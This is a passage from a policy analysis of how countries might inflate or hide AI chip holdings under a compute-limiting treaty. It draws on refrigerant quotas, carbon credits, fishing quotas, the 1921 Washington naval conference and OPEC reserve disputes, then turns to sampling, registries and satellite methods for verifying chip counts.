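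Benchmarks would also be hard to apply to AI compute, because AI companies have no common product like a tonne of cement. Training a model, answering questions and recommending videos use chips in different ways. A benchmark for electricity per calculation, like the one in the academic cap-and-trade proposal described earlier, would reward companies for using efficient chips, but also for using them heavily.

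A small surplus of chip permits would disappear faster than a surplus of carbon permits. Plants growing 1–2% a year need two to four years to use up a 4% surplus, while chip owners would fill a 4% gap in about two weeks at the current growth rate. But each chip permit issued by mistake would do more lasting damage. A carbon permit covers one tonne of emissions once, and Europe's first-phase permits expired after three years. Chips are a stock, so a permit to hold one could last as long as the treaty. Negotiators could make quotas expire and recalculate them, but that would create the updating problems described earlier.

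Europe's experience is also weak evidence that parties would not buy extra chips before a baseline date. A factory could raise a baseline averaged over several years only by burning more fuel year after year, and it could not resell that fuel afterwards. A chip buyer needs to own the chip only on the baseline date, and can use or resell it later. Most European companies also learned the rules after their base years had ended, while chip buyers might know the baseline date months in advance.

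## Where have parties built or produced more to earn a larger limit?

Companies and governments have built or produced more to earn a larger limit several times, mostly when it was cheap. Some Chinese chemical companies hurried to build factories before the years that would set their production limits. Russian plants made more waste gas once they could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Britain ordered four battlecruisers just before a naval conference, probably so it could offer to cancel them. The Chinese companies, the Russian plants and Britain could all still change their numbers, but most European companies learned which years would count towards their carbon permits too late to do so.

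### Refrigerant factories and the Kigali baseline

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the gases in most modern air conditioners and refrigerators. They replaced gases that damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. In October 2016 countries agreed to cut them under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For China and most other developing countries, the baseline is

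baseline = average HFC quantity in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

HCFCs are the older gases that HFCs replaced. Countries convert both into tonnes of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Each country has one baseline for production and another for consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that imported HFCs in 2021 therefore raised its consumption baseline even if it left them in a warehouse.

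China had to cap its HFCs at the baseline from 2024 and must cut them by 10% by 2029, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. The limit then falls in steps to 20% of the baseline in 2045.

Producers knew the baseline years more than three years before the first one began, which was long enough to build a factory. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), an article in a Chinese chemical-industry magazine, reports that some companies sped up construction so they could produce during those years and compete for larger quotas. They had seen prices rise sharply when the government introduced HCFC quotas, so they had good reason to expect the new quotas to be valuable.

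The table converts the new capacity that CCR reports into carbon dioxide, using the treaty's figures for each gas.

| Gas | New capacity (tonnes a year) | Warming effect per tonne (CO₂ = 1) | New capacity in CO₂ terms (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R32 | 80,000 | 675 | 54 |
| R125 | 60,000 | 3,500 | 210 |
| R134a | 30,000 | 1,430 | 43 |
| Total | 170,000 | | 307 |

R125 makes up about a third of the new tonnage but two-thirds of what that tonnage could add to the national baseline. A country that wanted the largest possible limit would therefore favour R125, much as a chip buyer would look for the most H100-equivalents per dollar.

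The new factories could have added around 20% to China's HFC production if they had run at full capacity. China consumed HFCs equivalent to 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, according to Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising*. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimates that China makes more than 70% of the world's HFCs and uses roughly half of them at home. Together these figures suggest that China produces about 1.5 billion tonnes a year in carbon dioxide terms, which is the baseline for the 20% estimate.

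Companies would have built some of these factories anyway, because HFCs were replacing HCFCs and demand was growing. But they added R134a capacity even though CCR reports falling sales of refrigerants for car air conditioning, the main use of R134a. CCR's account is moderately good evidence of a rush to build for quota. A trade magazine is well placed to report why its readers are building, but CCR doesn't separate the factories built for quota from the rest.

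A stronger claim about these producers is that they sold refrigerant at a loss in 2020–2022 to win quota. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a company sells one extra tonne in each of the three years and loses $1,000 on each. It has spent $3,000 and raised its average output by one tonne. If its quota follows the national schedule, by the end of 2044 that tonne of baseline will have allowed it to produce

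(5 × 1) + (6 × 0.9) + (5 × 0.7) + (5 × 0.5) = 16.4 tonnes

The company breaks even if the right to make a tonne is worth about $183, or about $480 if it discounts future income by 10% a year.

But losses in company accounts would not show that producers were chasing quota. If several companies open new factories at once, prices fall and most of them lose money for a while. They normally keep running as long as they can pay for materials, energy and wages, because closing would not recover the cost of the factory. Only a company that kept selling below those running costs would appear to be accepting losses to gain quota. The price rise after 2024 doesn't show that producers were chasing quota either, since a binding limit raises prices whether or not anyone rushed to produce more beforehand.

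China's limit also leaves room for its HFC use to grow, though much of that room could come from the formula rather than from inflated output. Suppose a country's HFC quantities were 100, 110 and 120 in the three baseline years, and its HCFC baseline was 60. Its limit is the HFC average of 110 plus an HCFC allowance of 39 (65% of 60), which makes 149. That is 24% above its latest annual figure, even if no one raised production to gain quota. Negotiators included the HCFC allowance because countries still had to replace those older gases.

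The formula works like a freeze on chips. If every Chinese producer makes more, China's limit rises, so producers have little reason to report each other. But the government can still change a company's quota later. In 2026 it raised the quota for HFC-245fa, a gas used in insulating foam, to reflect growing demand from new uses such as heat pumps, according to CHEAA, a Chinese appliance-industry site. If officials often adjust quotas to match demand, output in 2020–2022 will matter less over time.

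India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have a later baseline window, 2024–2026, and a freeze that starts in 2028. Their producers have had more than seven years' notice and could watch China go through the process first. Nobody can calculate these baselines until the window closes at the end of 2026. Even then, higher output will not prove that there was a rush, because people in hot countries are buying more air conditioners anyway. The figures for 2027 will be more useful, because extra production that year will earn no quota but the limit will not yet apply. A sudden drop would therefore suggest that companies had been producing to raise their baselines. China's equivalent year was 2023. Companies might also cut production in such a year to sell off stock, but that would not explain why they had built it up.

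### Plants that made waste gas in order to destroy it

Factories that make HCFC-22, an older refrigerant, also produce HFC-23 as waste. HFC-23 warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a plant that destroyed HFC-23 could earn one carbon credit for each equivalent tonne of carbon dioxide, or about 12,000 credits per tonne of HFC-23.

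Destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At that price, destroying a tonne of the gas would have earned a plant about €276,000 in profit. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) explains that credits for some waste gases could bring in more than it cost to make the factory's main product.

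Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, both powerful greenhouse gases. All of them increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more of it. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, the increase came in 2011, after three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents.

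This is the strongest evidence of cause and effect in any of these cases, because the same plants changed their behaviour when the reward changed. At two or more of them, waste gas rose without a matching rise in the main products, so ordinary growth can't explain the increase. Kollmuss told The Daily Star (*Carbon credits like 'printing money'*) that the researchers could not prove fraud. Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, rejected the claim.

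The Russian plants were responding to a payment for every extra tonne, not to a baseline. A closer parallel is the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto scheme for developing countries. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, found that some plants increased HCFC production in 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines. These plants later received too many credits while others received too few, and the study concluded that the two errors may have cancelled out. Some of the extra production may have met real demand for refrigerant.

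*Perverse incentives under the CDM* gives better evidence that plants responded to credits. It found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Growing demand for refrigerant is unlikely to explain this pattern, because demand would not normally rise and fall with the crediting rules.

Plants could respond quickly because they could produce more waste without building a new factory. The closest parallel in AI would be a quota based on computing work done instead of chips owned. A company could raise its total in a day by running pointless calculations on chips it already had. It would only have to pay for electricity and give up whatever other work the chips could have done.

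### Fishing for a catch record

Individual fishing quotas divide a fishery's total allowed catch among boat owners, often permanently and often in proportion to past catches. The method is common, and *Case studies on the allocation of transferable quota rights in fisheries* (Shotton, 2001) contains 23 studies of how regulators first divided up such rights. An owner who hears that quotas are coming has a reason to fish more, buy another boat or keep an old one working. This is another example of the share rule, because regulators set the total catch separately.

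The surf clam and ocean quahog fishery off the US Mid-Atlantic coast is a good place to look for this behaviour. According to the National Academies' *Sharing the Fish* (1999), it was the first fishery to get tradable individual quotas under the main US fishing law. Regulators had previously set annual and quarterly catch limits and restricted the time boats could spend fishing for surf clams. Because of the time restrictions, an owner could not build a better record just by fishing longer, but could keep more boats in the fishery than the fishery needed.

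*Quotas, Productivity, and Prices*, a study of anchovy fishing, describes two papers that used the change to quotas in the clam fishery as a natural experiment. Brandt (2007) and Walden and colleagues (2012) compared the boats' productivity and the owners' incentives to take part before and after the change. This is the right kind of comparison, because a simple count of boats can mislead when any fishery open to everyone tends to attract too many boats, whether or not anyone expects quotas.

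Owners who entered a fishery to gain quota would tend to join after regulators began discussing quotas and sell their shares soon after receiving them. They would do both more often than owners in similar fisheries where nobody had proposed quotas. Researchers would need data from every year of the discussions to detect this pattern. Studies of halibut fishing in British Columbia, which introduced individual quotas in 1991, used samples from 1988, 1991 and 1994. These samples can show how quotas changed the fishery, but they would miss a burst of fishing in 1989 or 1990.

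Fishery managers may discuss quotas in public for years, so boat owners can have plenty of notice. Some managers respond by announcing a control date, after which new catches may not count toward a quota. This precaution suggests that managers expect a rush to catch more fish, but it doesn't show how large the rush would be. Owners pay for fuel, wages and boats, and recover some of the money by selling the fish.

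### The navies of 1921

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is the closest match to a compute treaty between great powers, because the states were limiting a strategic stock they already held. After the First World War, the United States and Japan were building larger battleships, and the British navy wanted to do the same. On 8 July 1921, President Warren Harding invited the main naval powers to a conference, which opened 18 weeks later, on 12 November.

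On the first day of the conference, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed stopping all construction of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for at least ten years. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) lists the ships that each country would give up under the plan. Countries could later replace their old ships, within tonnage limits in the ratio 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

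| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to scrap or cancel | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Ships to keep | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Replacement limit in Hughes's plan | 500,000 tons | 500,000 tons | 300,000 tons |
| Limit in the final treaty | 525,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons |

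Japan would also abandon eight ships that it had planned but not begun. France and Italy would negotiate their limits later.

Hughes based the ratio on existing strength, and counted unfinished ships according to how much of the work was complete:

strength = finished tonnage + (fraction complete × full tonnage) for each unfinished ship

An unfinished ship would count in proportion to how much of it had been built, so a 40,000-ton battleship that was 60% complete would count as 24,000 tons. This helped the United States, which had spent more than $330 million on the 15 new ships that Secretary of State Hughes offered to scrap. In his telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes argued that the American offer was generous because a strict count would put the U.S.-Japan ratio nearer to 10:5 than 10:6.

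Japan objected. By early December naval experts from the three countries had no important disagreement about the figures, but they disagreed about whether to count unfinished ships, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921).

In Hughes's plan, Japan's finished capital ships came to about 460,000 tons and America's to about 728,000, so Japan had 63% of the American total. If the unfinished American ships were half complete on average and the Japanese ones a third complete (both fractions are invented), counting that work would bring Japan down to 54%, close to what Hughes claimed. Japanese naval planners wanted at least 70%, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, eventually accepted 60% in return for a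 promise from Britain and the United States not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

The United States began its 1916 building programme to match the British navy, not for the sake of a treaty, but it still got bargaining credit for ships that it then destroyed. A compute treaty that counted half-built data centres or chips on order could have the same effect. A country could start several projects before the baseline date, receive quota for the work done so far, and then give up the projects as a concession.

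Hughes's plan did block some ways of enlarging a fleet in response to the announcement. He proposed letting each country finish any cruiser or destroyer whose keel it had laid by 11 November, the day before he spoke. He also proposed banning countries from acquiring warships abroad.

### Britain's four battlecruisers

Britain comes closest to having inflated its naval position on purpose. The navy had wanted new capital ships since 1920, but Prime Minister David Lloyd George's cabinet kept delaying them. The historian Matthew Wright writes on the website Navy General Board that this changed quickly after Harding's invitation. Parliament approved the money on 3 August. The government ordered three battlecruisers on 24 October and a fourth on 1 November, 11 days before the conference opened. It suspended the orders within days of the opening and cancelled them in February 1922.

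Wright concludes that the cabinet never seriously intended to pay for the ships. Britain needed something better to offer than old battleships it already planned to scrap. The government gave a different reason at the time. According to The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921), Leo Amery, who spoke for the navy in Parliament, said the ships would only replace obsolete ones. The order may have had more than one purpose, since it also gave Britain a head start if the conference failed.

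A later answer by Amery fits Wright's account. According to Hansard (1922), the record of parliamentary debates, he said in December 1922 that Britain would have 22 capital ships of fighting value under the treaty and 23 without it. The United States would have 20 instead of 41, and Japan 10 instead of 23. The British figure without a treaty seems too low to include four new battlecruisers.

Britain got credit for cancelling the four battlecruisers it had ordered, since Hughes's plan listed their 172,000 tons among its sacrifices. It is much less clear that ordering them raised Britain's limit, because Hughes had proposed equality with the United States anyway and Britain already had the larger finished fleet. Amery could not tell Parliament in December 1921 how much cancelling the contracts would cost, but it must have been far less than the cost of building the ships.

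Japan also ordered two battleships, the *Kii* and the *Owari*, in October 1921, according to Osprey Publishing's *Super Battleships of World War I*. It never laid them down. The timing looks similar to that of the British orders, but the Japanese orders are weaker evidence of bargaining because both ships belonged to an existing programme.

### The dispute over the Mutsu

The hardest argument at the conference was about the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed among the unfinished ships to scrap. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it, as Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio* reported a week later. The navy had done so on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened and the same day Britain ordered its first three battlecruisers.

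Japan began building the ship in June 1918, more than three years before Harding's invitation, so it was not a response to the conference, though the date was convenient. The eighteen weeks between the invitation and the conference were enough time to order a battleship or finish one, but far too short to build one. At most, the navy might have hurried the last few weeks of work.

Kato refused to give up the *Mutsu*, and by 30 November the talks had stalled. He then negotiated privately for several days with Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the leader of the British delegation. Wright describes the bargaining in a second article for Navy General Board. Hughes said that if Japan kept the ship, the United States and Britain would have to build too. Balfour asked for two ships of the battlecruiser design that Britain had just ordered, but accepted two smaller battleships of 35,000 tons.

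Under the final deal, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped older tonnage. The United States could finish two battleships, both about 90% complete, if it scrapped two older ones. Britain could build two new battleships if it scrapped four old ones. The treaty therefore allowed five more new battleships than Hughes's plan.

The ratio stayed at 10:10:6, but everyone's replacement limit rose by 5%. Japan kept one 33,800-ton ship, which raised its own limit by 15,000 tons and each rival's by 25,000 tons. The countries fixed their shares, as under a share rule, but raised the total to fit a ship Japan already had, as under a freeze.

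It isn't obvious that Japan gained much relative to the United States. According to Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes explained that the *Mutsu* made little difference to tonnage but a considerable difference to "efficiency", because its design drew on lessons from the 1916 Battle of Jutland. Wright counts one new ship for each country under the original plan, and two for Japan, three for the United States and three for Britain under the deal, so Japan went from equality to two-thirds of the American number. Amery counted more American ships as modern. By his count, Japan would have gone from one ship against three American ones to two against five. The same argument could arise under a chip treaty if the units inspectors used undervalued one side's newer chips.

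### When parties rushed

The cases differ in how much notice parties had, what they could change in that time, and how clearly the limit caused their response.

| Case | Notice | Response | Cost | Evidence that the limit or credits caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HFC factories | More than 3 years before the window | 170,000 tonnes a year of new capacity, including ordinary growth | High, but companies could sell the gas | Moderate |
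| Russian waste gas | Little needed | Record waste-gas output from 2011 | Low for the plants | Strong |
| Fishing boats | Often years | Unclear | Fuel, wages and boats, less fish sales | Weak on size |
| British battlecruisers | 18 weeks | Four ships ordered | Cancellation costs | Strong on motive, weak on effect |
| The *Mutsu* | 18 weeks | One ship commissioned, begun in 1918 | Little extra, since the ship was nearly ready | Weak |

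Long notice mattered most where parties needed to build something. Chinese chemical companies had time to add factories, while Britain had time only to sign contracts. AI chips fall between these cases, because a country could not build a chip factory in 18 weeks but could order chips, rent them or bring a nearly finished cluster into service. If orders counted towards a baseline, buyers might order far more chips than chipmakers could deliver, as Chinese companies did with the H20, and cancel the rest after the count.

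The responses also cost little compared with what parties hoped to gain. Refrigerant makers could sell their extra output, the Russian plants could destroy theirs for very little, and Britain could cancel its ships before paying for most of the work. None of these cases shows a party spending heavily on something it expected to be useless. This supports the earlier calculation that companies that only weakly expected a quota would mainly buy chips sooner and retire them later.

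Parties also had different reasons to watch each other. A Chinese refrigerant company lost nothing if another company's extra output raised the national limit. At Washington, every ship that one country kept was a possible threat to the others, so the United States and Britain demanded new ships in exchange for letting Japan keep the *Mutsu*. If China came to compute talks with a large new cluster and refused to give it up, the United States would probably ask to keep or build more too. Negotiators could preserve the agreed ratio by raising the cap for both, but the treaty would then permit more computing power than its first draft did.

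## Could parties overstate or hide their chips?

A party could inflate its baseline by claiming chips that it has only ordered, that another country also claims, or that do not exist. Inspectors should catch most invented chips, because they can ask to see any chip a party claims. Hidden chips are much harder to find, and extra quota probably would not persuade a government to declare a cluster it wanted to keep secret.

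Reported baseline inflation means claiming more chips than one has. It is cheaper than buying chips and doesn't add to the world's computing power, but it can shift quotas just as much.

### Which chips count, and for whom

Much of this inflation could be legal. A treaty that based each country's quota on "the chips it holds on 1 January" would leave at least seven questions unanswered.

| Chips in question | Who gains if they count | Possible effect |
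|---|---|---|
| On order | Buyers who can cancel after the count | Almost unlimited, since orders can exceed what factories make |
| In storage | Buyers who lack power or buildings | 25–67% more than the chips running at the end of 2025 |
| Leased through a cloud | The user's country | About a third more for China |
| Hosted abroad | The host country, if location decides | Moves chips between countries |
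| Owned by a subsidiary | The parent's country or the subsidiary's | Moves chips between countries |
| Smuggled | Mainly China | 100,000 to 1 million H100s |
| Obsolete | Countries with older chips | About 2% of all computing power sold, for chips over four years old |

The figure for leased chips assumes that China rents a quarter of its AI computing capacity abroad, the Institute for Progress estimate given earlier. If so, counting chips by user instead of location would raise China's total by a third, though the new US rule on foreign data centres may shrink the difference.

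The smuggling estimate comes from Scher and colleagues. A million smuggled H100s would equal half of the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had received by the end of 2025, though that total may already include some of them. Counting smuggled chips would reward smuggling, but excluding them would make it harder to find out how many chips China has, because their owners would have a reason to keep them hidden.

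Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. Under a holdings-based quota, owners might also pass off broken chips as working ones, so inspectors would need to switch some of the chips on.

Parties could also choose favorable ratios for converting different chips into one unit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to publish regular audited accounts of how they use their computing power, including the conversion ratios they use. Letting each company publish its own ratios is enough for voluntary disclosure, but a treaty would need one table of ratios for all parties.

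### One cluster, two claims

Take the three imaginary countries from earlier, which own 60, 30 and 10 million chips, under a share rule with a cap of 100 million. Suppose 5 million of country A's chips are in data centres in country C. Both countries claim them, A because its company owns them and C because they are on its soil.

| Millions | Counted by owner | Counted by location | Claimed by both |
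|---|---|---|---|
| A's quota | 60 | 55 | 57.1 |
| B's quota | 30 | 30 | 28.6 |
| C's quota | 10 | 15 | 14.3 |
| Total chips claimed | 100 | 100 | 105 |

B has nothing to do with the cluster but loses 1.4 million units of quota, worth about $71 billion at the invented permit value of $50,000. A and C together gain what B loses. Each does better when both claim the cluster than when only the other does, so they might agree not to contest each other's claims.

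Under a freeze, B would keep its 30 million and have little reason to object. But the cap would rise to 105 million, including permits for 5 million chips that do not exist. If a company from B rented the cluster, B might claim it too.

Negotiators could prevent this by listing every chip once, by serial number, under one country. They would still have to choose between the owner's country, the host country and the user's country. Counting by owner would favour the United States, whose cloud companies have data centres worldwide. It would also encourage companies to move chips into subsidiaries registered wherever quota is most valuable, unless the treaty traced ownership to the ultimate parent company. Counting by location is harder to manipulate with paperwork, but it would give host countries quota for chips that a foreign company paid for and might later move.

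### Oil reserves that grew on paper

The best-known case of suspected overstatement comes from OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that limits its members' production. Between 1984 and 1988, five members raised their reported reserves by 237 billion barrels, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data*. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991 (billions of barrels)* gives somewhat different dates and a much larger increase for Iraq.

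| Country | Increase in billion barrels, Oil & Gas Journal | Increase in billion barrels, The Geography of Transport Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 85 (1988) | 88 (1990) |
| United Arab Emirates | More than 64 (1986) | Not given |
| Iran | 34 (1986) | Not given |
| Iraq | 28 (1987) | 53 (1988) |
| Kuwait | 26 (1984) | 26 (1985) |

The Geography of Transport Systems argues that these countries were mainly trying to get larger quotas. The increases were sudden, they followed no major discoveries, and oil prices were falling. Oil & Gas Journal, however, calls quotas only one of the explanations. It adds that a country's quota at the time depended partly on its reserves.

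It is unclear how much OPEC quotas depended on reported reserves. In 1986 OPEC's members listed eight criteria for a lasting quota formula, including reserves, production capacity and past production, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge*. They never agreed on how much weight each should have, according to MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988), so reporting a given amount of extra reserves did not earn a fixed amount of quota. But governments that expected reserves to count had a reason to report more, much as a country might stockpile chips before a treaty is written.

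The main rival explanation is that the old figures were too low. Foreign companies ran many of these fields until governments took them over, mostly in the 1970s, and may have estimated conservatively. Reserves are also a judgement about how much oil is worth extracting:

reserves = oil in the ground × share that can be recovered

If a country has 200 billion barrels in the ground and its engineers raise the recoverable share from 30% to 45%, its reserves go from 60 to 90 billion barrels without any new discoveries. Falling prices would normally lower that share, but Gulf oil was so cheap to produce that the effect may have been small.

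Both explanations could be true. A government with an honest reason to revise its figures could still time the revision for when a higher number would help it in quota talks. Several rivals made large revisions within a few years, which suggests that quotas influenced the timing but is weaker evidence that the new figures were wrong. Outsiders could not settle the question because they had no access to the fields or the engineering data.

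### OPEC+ brings in outside assessors

OPEC+, which adds Russia and other producers to OPEC, is now trying to base quotas on something outsiders can measure. In November 2025 its ministers approved yearly assessments of each member's maximum sustainable production capacity, to serve as baselines from 2027, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). Argus also reported that the group had wanted new baselines for 2025, but disagreements about the process delayed them twice.

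The business news site Enterprise defines capacity as the output a country can bring online within 90 days and sustain for a year. Each OPEC+ member's quota would then be the same percentage of its capacity. At 80%, for example, a country that persuaded the assessors to raise their estimate of its capacity by 500,000 barrels a day would gain 400,000 barrels a day of quota. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ holds October production targets steady as focus shifts to 2027 quotas* (2026) notes that countries that invested in extra capacity have a reason to seek higher baselines, and that an increase for one could affect the others' allocations.

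DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a consulting firm in Dallas, assessed the production capacity of most OPEC+ members. Other assessors covered Russia and Venezuela, but Iran relied on its own data, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). Even an outside assessor has to use some judgement. An article on DeGolyer and MacNaughton's website notes that OPEC+ has not pumped without production targets for more than five years, so nobody has recently seen how much its members can produce at full capacity.

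The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq says is too low, and Kazakhstan also disputes its result, according to Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*. Iraq has warned that it may leave the group if its quota does not rise. Angola already left at the start of 2024 after a large cut to its baseline, as PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand* recounts.

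On 29 November 2026, ministers accepted the results as a reference for the 2027 baselines but set no new quotas and published no country figures, according to Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026). Members that object have until the end of March 2027 to talk to the consultants. Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reports that the group will decide the baseline levels on 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows.

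Outside assessment can therefore narrow a dispute to a few numbers without making anyone accept them. Chip inspectors would have an easier technical job, since they can check whether a chip is in the rack. But they would still face countries that, like Iraq, get a lower count than they expected and can threaten to walk out.

A treaty could also apply the 90-day test to stored chips, counting any chip that its owner could have running within 90 days and keep running for a year. This would include chips waiting for a technician but not chips waiting two years for a transformer.

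### Would a quota persuade parties to declare their chips?

Most work on verifying AI treaties assumes that parties will want to hide chips. A government that hopes to train a forbidden model needs a cluster that inspectors do not know about. Under a quota based on existing holdings, however, a party that hides a chip also gives up the quota it would have received for it.

How much the party gives up depends on the rule. Under a freeze, each declared chip earns one unit of quota, so an owner with nothing to hide loses nothing by declaring. Under a share rule with a cap equal to half the existing stock, a country with 15% of the world's chips gains 0.425 of a unit for each extra chip it declares, and a country with 75% gains only 0.125. Either country could keep full use of the chip by hiding it. The reward for declaring is smallest for the country with the most chips to hide, and it shrinks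 as the cap gets tighter.

Even a generous reward probably would not deter a government that wanted a secret project, because the project would need so few of its chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach their proposed training limit in under three hours, and 10,000 in a little over a day. For a country with 15 million chips, hiding 100,000 means leaving out less than 1% of its stock. With the cap equal to the world's stock and permits worth $50,000, the country would give up quota worth about $4.25 billion, which a government might well accept if it thought secret AI development was vital to its security.

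The reward should work better on companies and universities that don't want to break the treaty but might not bother to report a small cluster. As with stockpiling, though, it will reach them only if their government passes on some of the quota. Otherwise the government may have to pay them to report their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips outright, or offering owners cheap electricity if they move their chips to monitored sites.

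Declarations would also be less reliable evidence than they are in an ordinary arms-control treaty. A country that admits to having a missile usually has one, since the admission brings only limits and inspections. But declaring chips would earn a country a larger quota, so inspectors would have to look for false claims as well as undeclared chips. A country could even overstate its ordinary clusters while hiding a small, very good one.

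### Checking the stock that exists today

Inspectors can test a list of claimed chips by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see them. If a fraction f of the listed chips do not exist, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of a country's declared chips don't exist, inspectors who check a random sample of 60 have about a 95% chance of discovering the fraud. If only 1% don't exist, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Both samples are tiny for a country with millions of chips. The inspectors must choose the chips themselves and arrive quickly, or the owner could move real chips to the next inspection site before they get there.

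Sampling from the list cannot find chips that are missing from it, so the available methods differ a good deal in what they can detect.

| Method | Invented chips | Hidden chips | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and production records | Good for totals | Shows how many are missing, not where | Owners known for 15.7 of 20.2 million chips |
| Registry of serial numbers | Good | Good only if every maker reports every chip | None |
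| Inspections | Good | Only at sites inspectors can identify | None |
| Satellite images | Poor | Good above about 10 megawatts, unless concealed | 15% of chips located |
| Audited usage logs | Partial | Poor | About 6% error claimed, for use |

Production records limit how many chips all parties together can claim. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a website that accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, notes that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run. If parties claim 105 million chips and the makers have shipped 100 million, at least one claim or record is wrong. To find the error, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers and let foreign inspectors check samples. Chinese factories would also have to make their records available.

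The best public test of such records comes from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, as reported in *How to Catch a GPU*. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

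Finding the buildings is harder. Epoch AI had identified sites holding only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. With public evidence alone, inspectors could check a quota based on ownership far more easily than one based on location. Government inspectors with a right of entry should do much better than researchers working from permits and photographs.

A registry would make it easier to detect both overstated and hidden holdings. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording who holds it, and auditing holders at random. This works best for new chips, since nobody has kept such a registry for the millions already sold.

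Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. They would have inspectors count the chips once and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they allowed the visits. The speed at which future chips respond to signals from servers around the world might prove their location, but somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its responses.

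Counting chips in stages would give parties a chance to cheat. Scher and colleagues want authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that a staged approach may give states more opportunities to hide chips. A party seeking a larger quota could also have the same chips counted twice, in a large cluster on day 1 and a small one on day 100, unless inspectors recorded serial numbers.

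Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites. In one test described in *How to Catch a GPU*, a computer program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Large sites have cooling towers that look odd on a building of their size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. None of the sites in the test were disguised. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it.

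Dean and Larsen claim that strong auditing could limit errors to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. The figure is a projection rather than a trial result, and it concerns how companies divide their computing power between research and customers. They also identify computing power outside a company's declared systems as a loophole, and a count of chips would need to detect that undeclared computing power.

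These figures, taken at face value, suggest that a count could miss about 5% of the world's chips. If it missed the same proportion of each country's chips, no country's share would change. But if all the missing chips were in China, which has about 10% of the total, China's true holdings would be about 50% larger than its declared ones.

### Proving what existed in the past

An inspector can count the chips in a building today but not the chips that were there last January. If a treaty uses an earlier baseline date, inspectors have to work backwards:

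past holding = chips counted today − chips acquired since + chips disposed of since

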